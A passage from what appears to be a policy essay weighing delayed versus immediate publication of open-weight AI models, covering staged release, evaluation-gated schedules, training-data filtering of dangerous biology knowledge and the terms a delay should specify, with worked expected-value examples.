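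A law that covered every supplier would do more. If it raised the middle figure from 30% to 80%, it would reduce harm by 24%. NTI wants Congress to pass such a law early in 2027 and the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year of its passage. If the rules arrived 15 months after the developer finished its model, waiting would lose 12.5 units and would be worthwhile only if more than about half of the harm from immediate release would come too early for the rules to prevent. But Hopkins describes gridlock in Congress, and the White House policy came 15 months after its deadline, so a developer that promised to wait for the law could easily wait for years.

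### GPT-2 and release in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published smaller versions first. The largest weights followed 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still can.

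Releasing smaller versions of a model first may not reveal a danger that appears only at a certain level of capability. The larger model might help novices in the laboratory even if a smaller one doesn't. A developer can avoid this problem by widening access to the same model in stages. It might start with outside testers, then add vetted biologists, then paying customers, and publish the weights only after that.

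Each stage also has to last long enough for people to learn something about the model. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Eleven days is enough for benchmarks or a quick outside check, since SecureBio had preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days, but it is far too short for a laboratory trial. Commey also lists three well-known models, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, whose developers published the weights on the day they announced them, so any learning had to happen before the announcement.

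### Thinking Machines and the most open option

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) is a more recent policy of the same kind, from an American company that publishes open models. The company considers both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It says it will choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. Intermediate steps could include monitored access, retraining on the company's servers and early access for vetted defenders. The company also accepts that a model it holds back today may become less risky as defences improve, which is the reasoning behind the calculation with *d*.

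The company had recently published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff first ran their own tests, including tests of chemical and biological weapons risks. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling, with FAR.AI covering weapons and cyberattacks. A further study retrained the models to bring out their worst capabilities. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It did not treat a lack of new dangerous capabilities as sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

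Inkling was a relatively easy case because it was not at the frontier and the company could compare it with already public models. The policy will be harder to apply to a model that has no comparable open model. If each step requires supporting evidence and the evidence stays unclear, the model stays at its current stage. Özcan and colleagues' evidence-first rule has the same effect.

### Scheduled release after an evaluation

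The Manhattan Institute would make release the normal outcome. American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes requiring any laboratory that uses the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

A release schedule reduces one of the lasting harms of delay, the loss of developers to Chinese models. The institute argues that developers choose these models partly because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them. A company may wait for an American model it knows will arrive in June, but it is unlikely to wait for one with no release date. The schedule also gives evaluators a deadline and makes any postponement visible.

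The difficulty is again a model whose evaluation is inconclusive. If "pass" means only that the evaluators found no danger, a weak test will let most dangerous models through on time, but if it means that they established safety, few capable models may ever pass. The institute itself says that the range of models good enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratory's intellectual property may be narrow. Legal benefits that depend on publishing would also give laboratories a reason to prefer lenient evaluators, so who appoints the evaluators matters as much as the schedule.

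### Publishing a model without the dangerous knowledge

A developer can also train a model on data with the dangerous material removed, publish its weights, and offer the full version, trained on all the data, only as a service. If this works, most users get open weights immediately, and the developer has to choose between release, delay and continued control only for the full version.

In the base example, publishing the full model brings 100 units of benefit and an expected loss of 100. Suppose a filtered model keeps 80% of the benefit and removes 70% of the danger. Publishing it now is worth 80 − 30 = 50, compared with 37.5 for waiting a year for the 70% test. In this example, a filtered version is worth publishing whenever filtering removes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit.

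The evidence on whether filtering works is mixed. Casper and colleagues report several studies in which it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, including the experiments described earlier, in which the effect survived extensive retraining. One of the filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI's researchers found that their filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the results may depend on the details of how the filtering is done, and that removing material on a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. Developers often do not report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

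Larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they might learn from a few documents that slipped through or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Checking the filtered model also requires proxy tests, so filtering doesn't avoid all the problems of measurement. A developer may find out only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and would then have to start again. Filtering is therefore most useful for the next model. A developer with a finished, unfiltered model would have to compare the cost of training another with the drawbacks of waiting.

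### The terms of a delay

When a developer announces a delay, it should state the question it wants to answer, the evidence that would end the delay, who decides, when the delay expires, and what happens by default if the evidence is still unclear then.

- Question: does the model help novices complete laboratory work more often than the best existing open model does?
- Evidence: a trial with 353 people in each group, which has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. A significant rise means withholding the weights, and anything less means publishing them.
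- Decider: a panel of five people with no stake in the product, by majority vote.
- Expiry: twelve months after the announcement.
- Default: if the trial has produced no result by then, the developer withholds the weights and says so.

Leaving out any one of these changes what the delay is.

| Missing term | What is likely to happen | What the delay becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Staff run whatever tests they have, and the results bear on no particular decision | An empty pause |
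| Evidence | Critics can always ask for one more test, or the developer can call any result reassuring | An unannounced ban in the first case, an empty pause in the second |
| Decider | Nobody has the authority to end the delay, so it continues | An unannounced ban |
| Expiry date | Each month looks like a bad time to take the risk | An unannounced ban |
| Default | The date passes, and the developer either extends the delay or publishes without having learned anything | An unannounced ban or an empty pause |

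If the developer in the base example pauses for a year and does nothing with the time, it loses 10 units of benefit and the danger stays the same. An unannounced ban does more damage, because people who expect the weights may put off choosing another model, and nobody has to defend a decision the developer hasn't admitted making. When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, it gave no new date. It released the weights within weeks, but outsiders couldn't have known it would.

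The evidence can come from progress on defences as well as from tests of the model. A developer waiting for defences could name a milestone, such as a certain share of DNA suppliers passing NIST's checks. Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to work that defenders have finished rather than to elapsed time. Some events should reopen the decision early. Commey's examples include the release of comparable foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running the model, and a failure to deploy promised protections. The release of comparable weights might end a delay because withholding the model no longer protects anyone, while a failure to deploy protections might justify withholding it beyond the planned date.

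It matters who decides because the developer's own interests can favor either delay or release. A company that sells access to a hosted model earns money for as long as the delay lasts, and may find reasons to extend it. One that wants its model to become an industry standard gains from publishing early, while other people bear the harm from any misuse. An outside panel reduces the influence of both incentives. If several developers agreed to use the same panel, and its members judged the evidence independently, it would also protect against the unilateralist's curse.

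The right default depends on how likely the danger seemed at the start. In the base example, publishing after an uninformative year is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 0.09, so the default should be to publish below that threshold and withhold above it. Defences that cut the harm by a quarter would raise the threshold to 0.12. The developer should settle the default before the delay begins, because after a year of inconclusive tests both sides will claim that the lack of an answer supports them. Even if the default is to withhold, an expiry date is useful because it tells people waiting for the weights when they can expect a final decision. If the weights won't be released, they can then build on something else.
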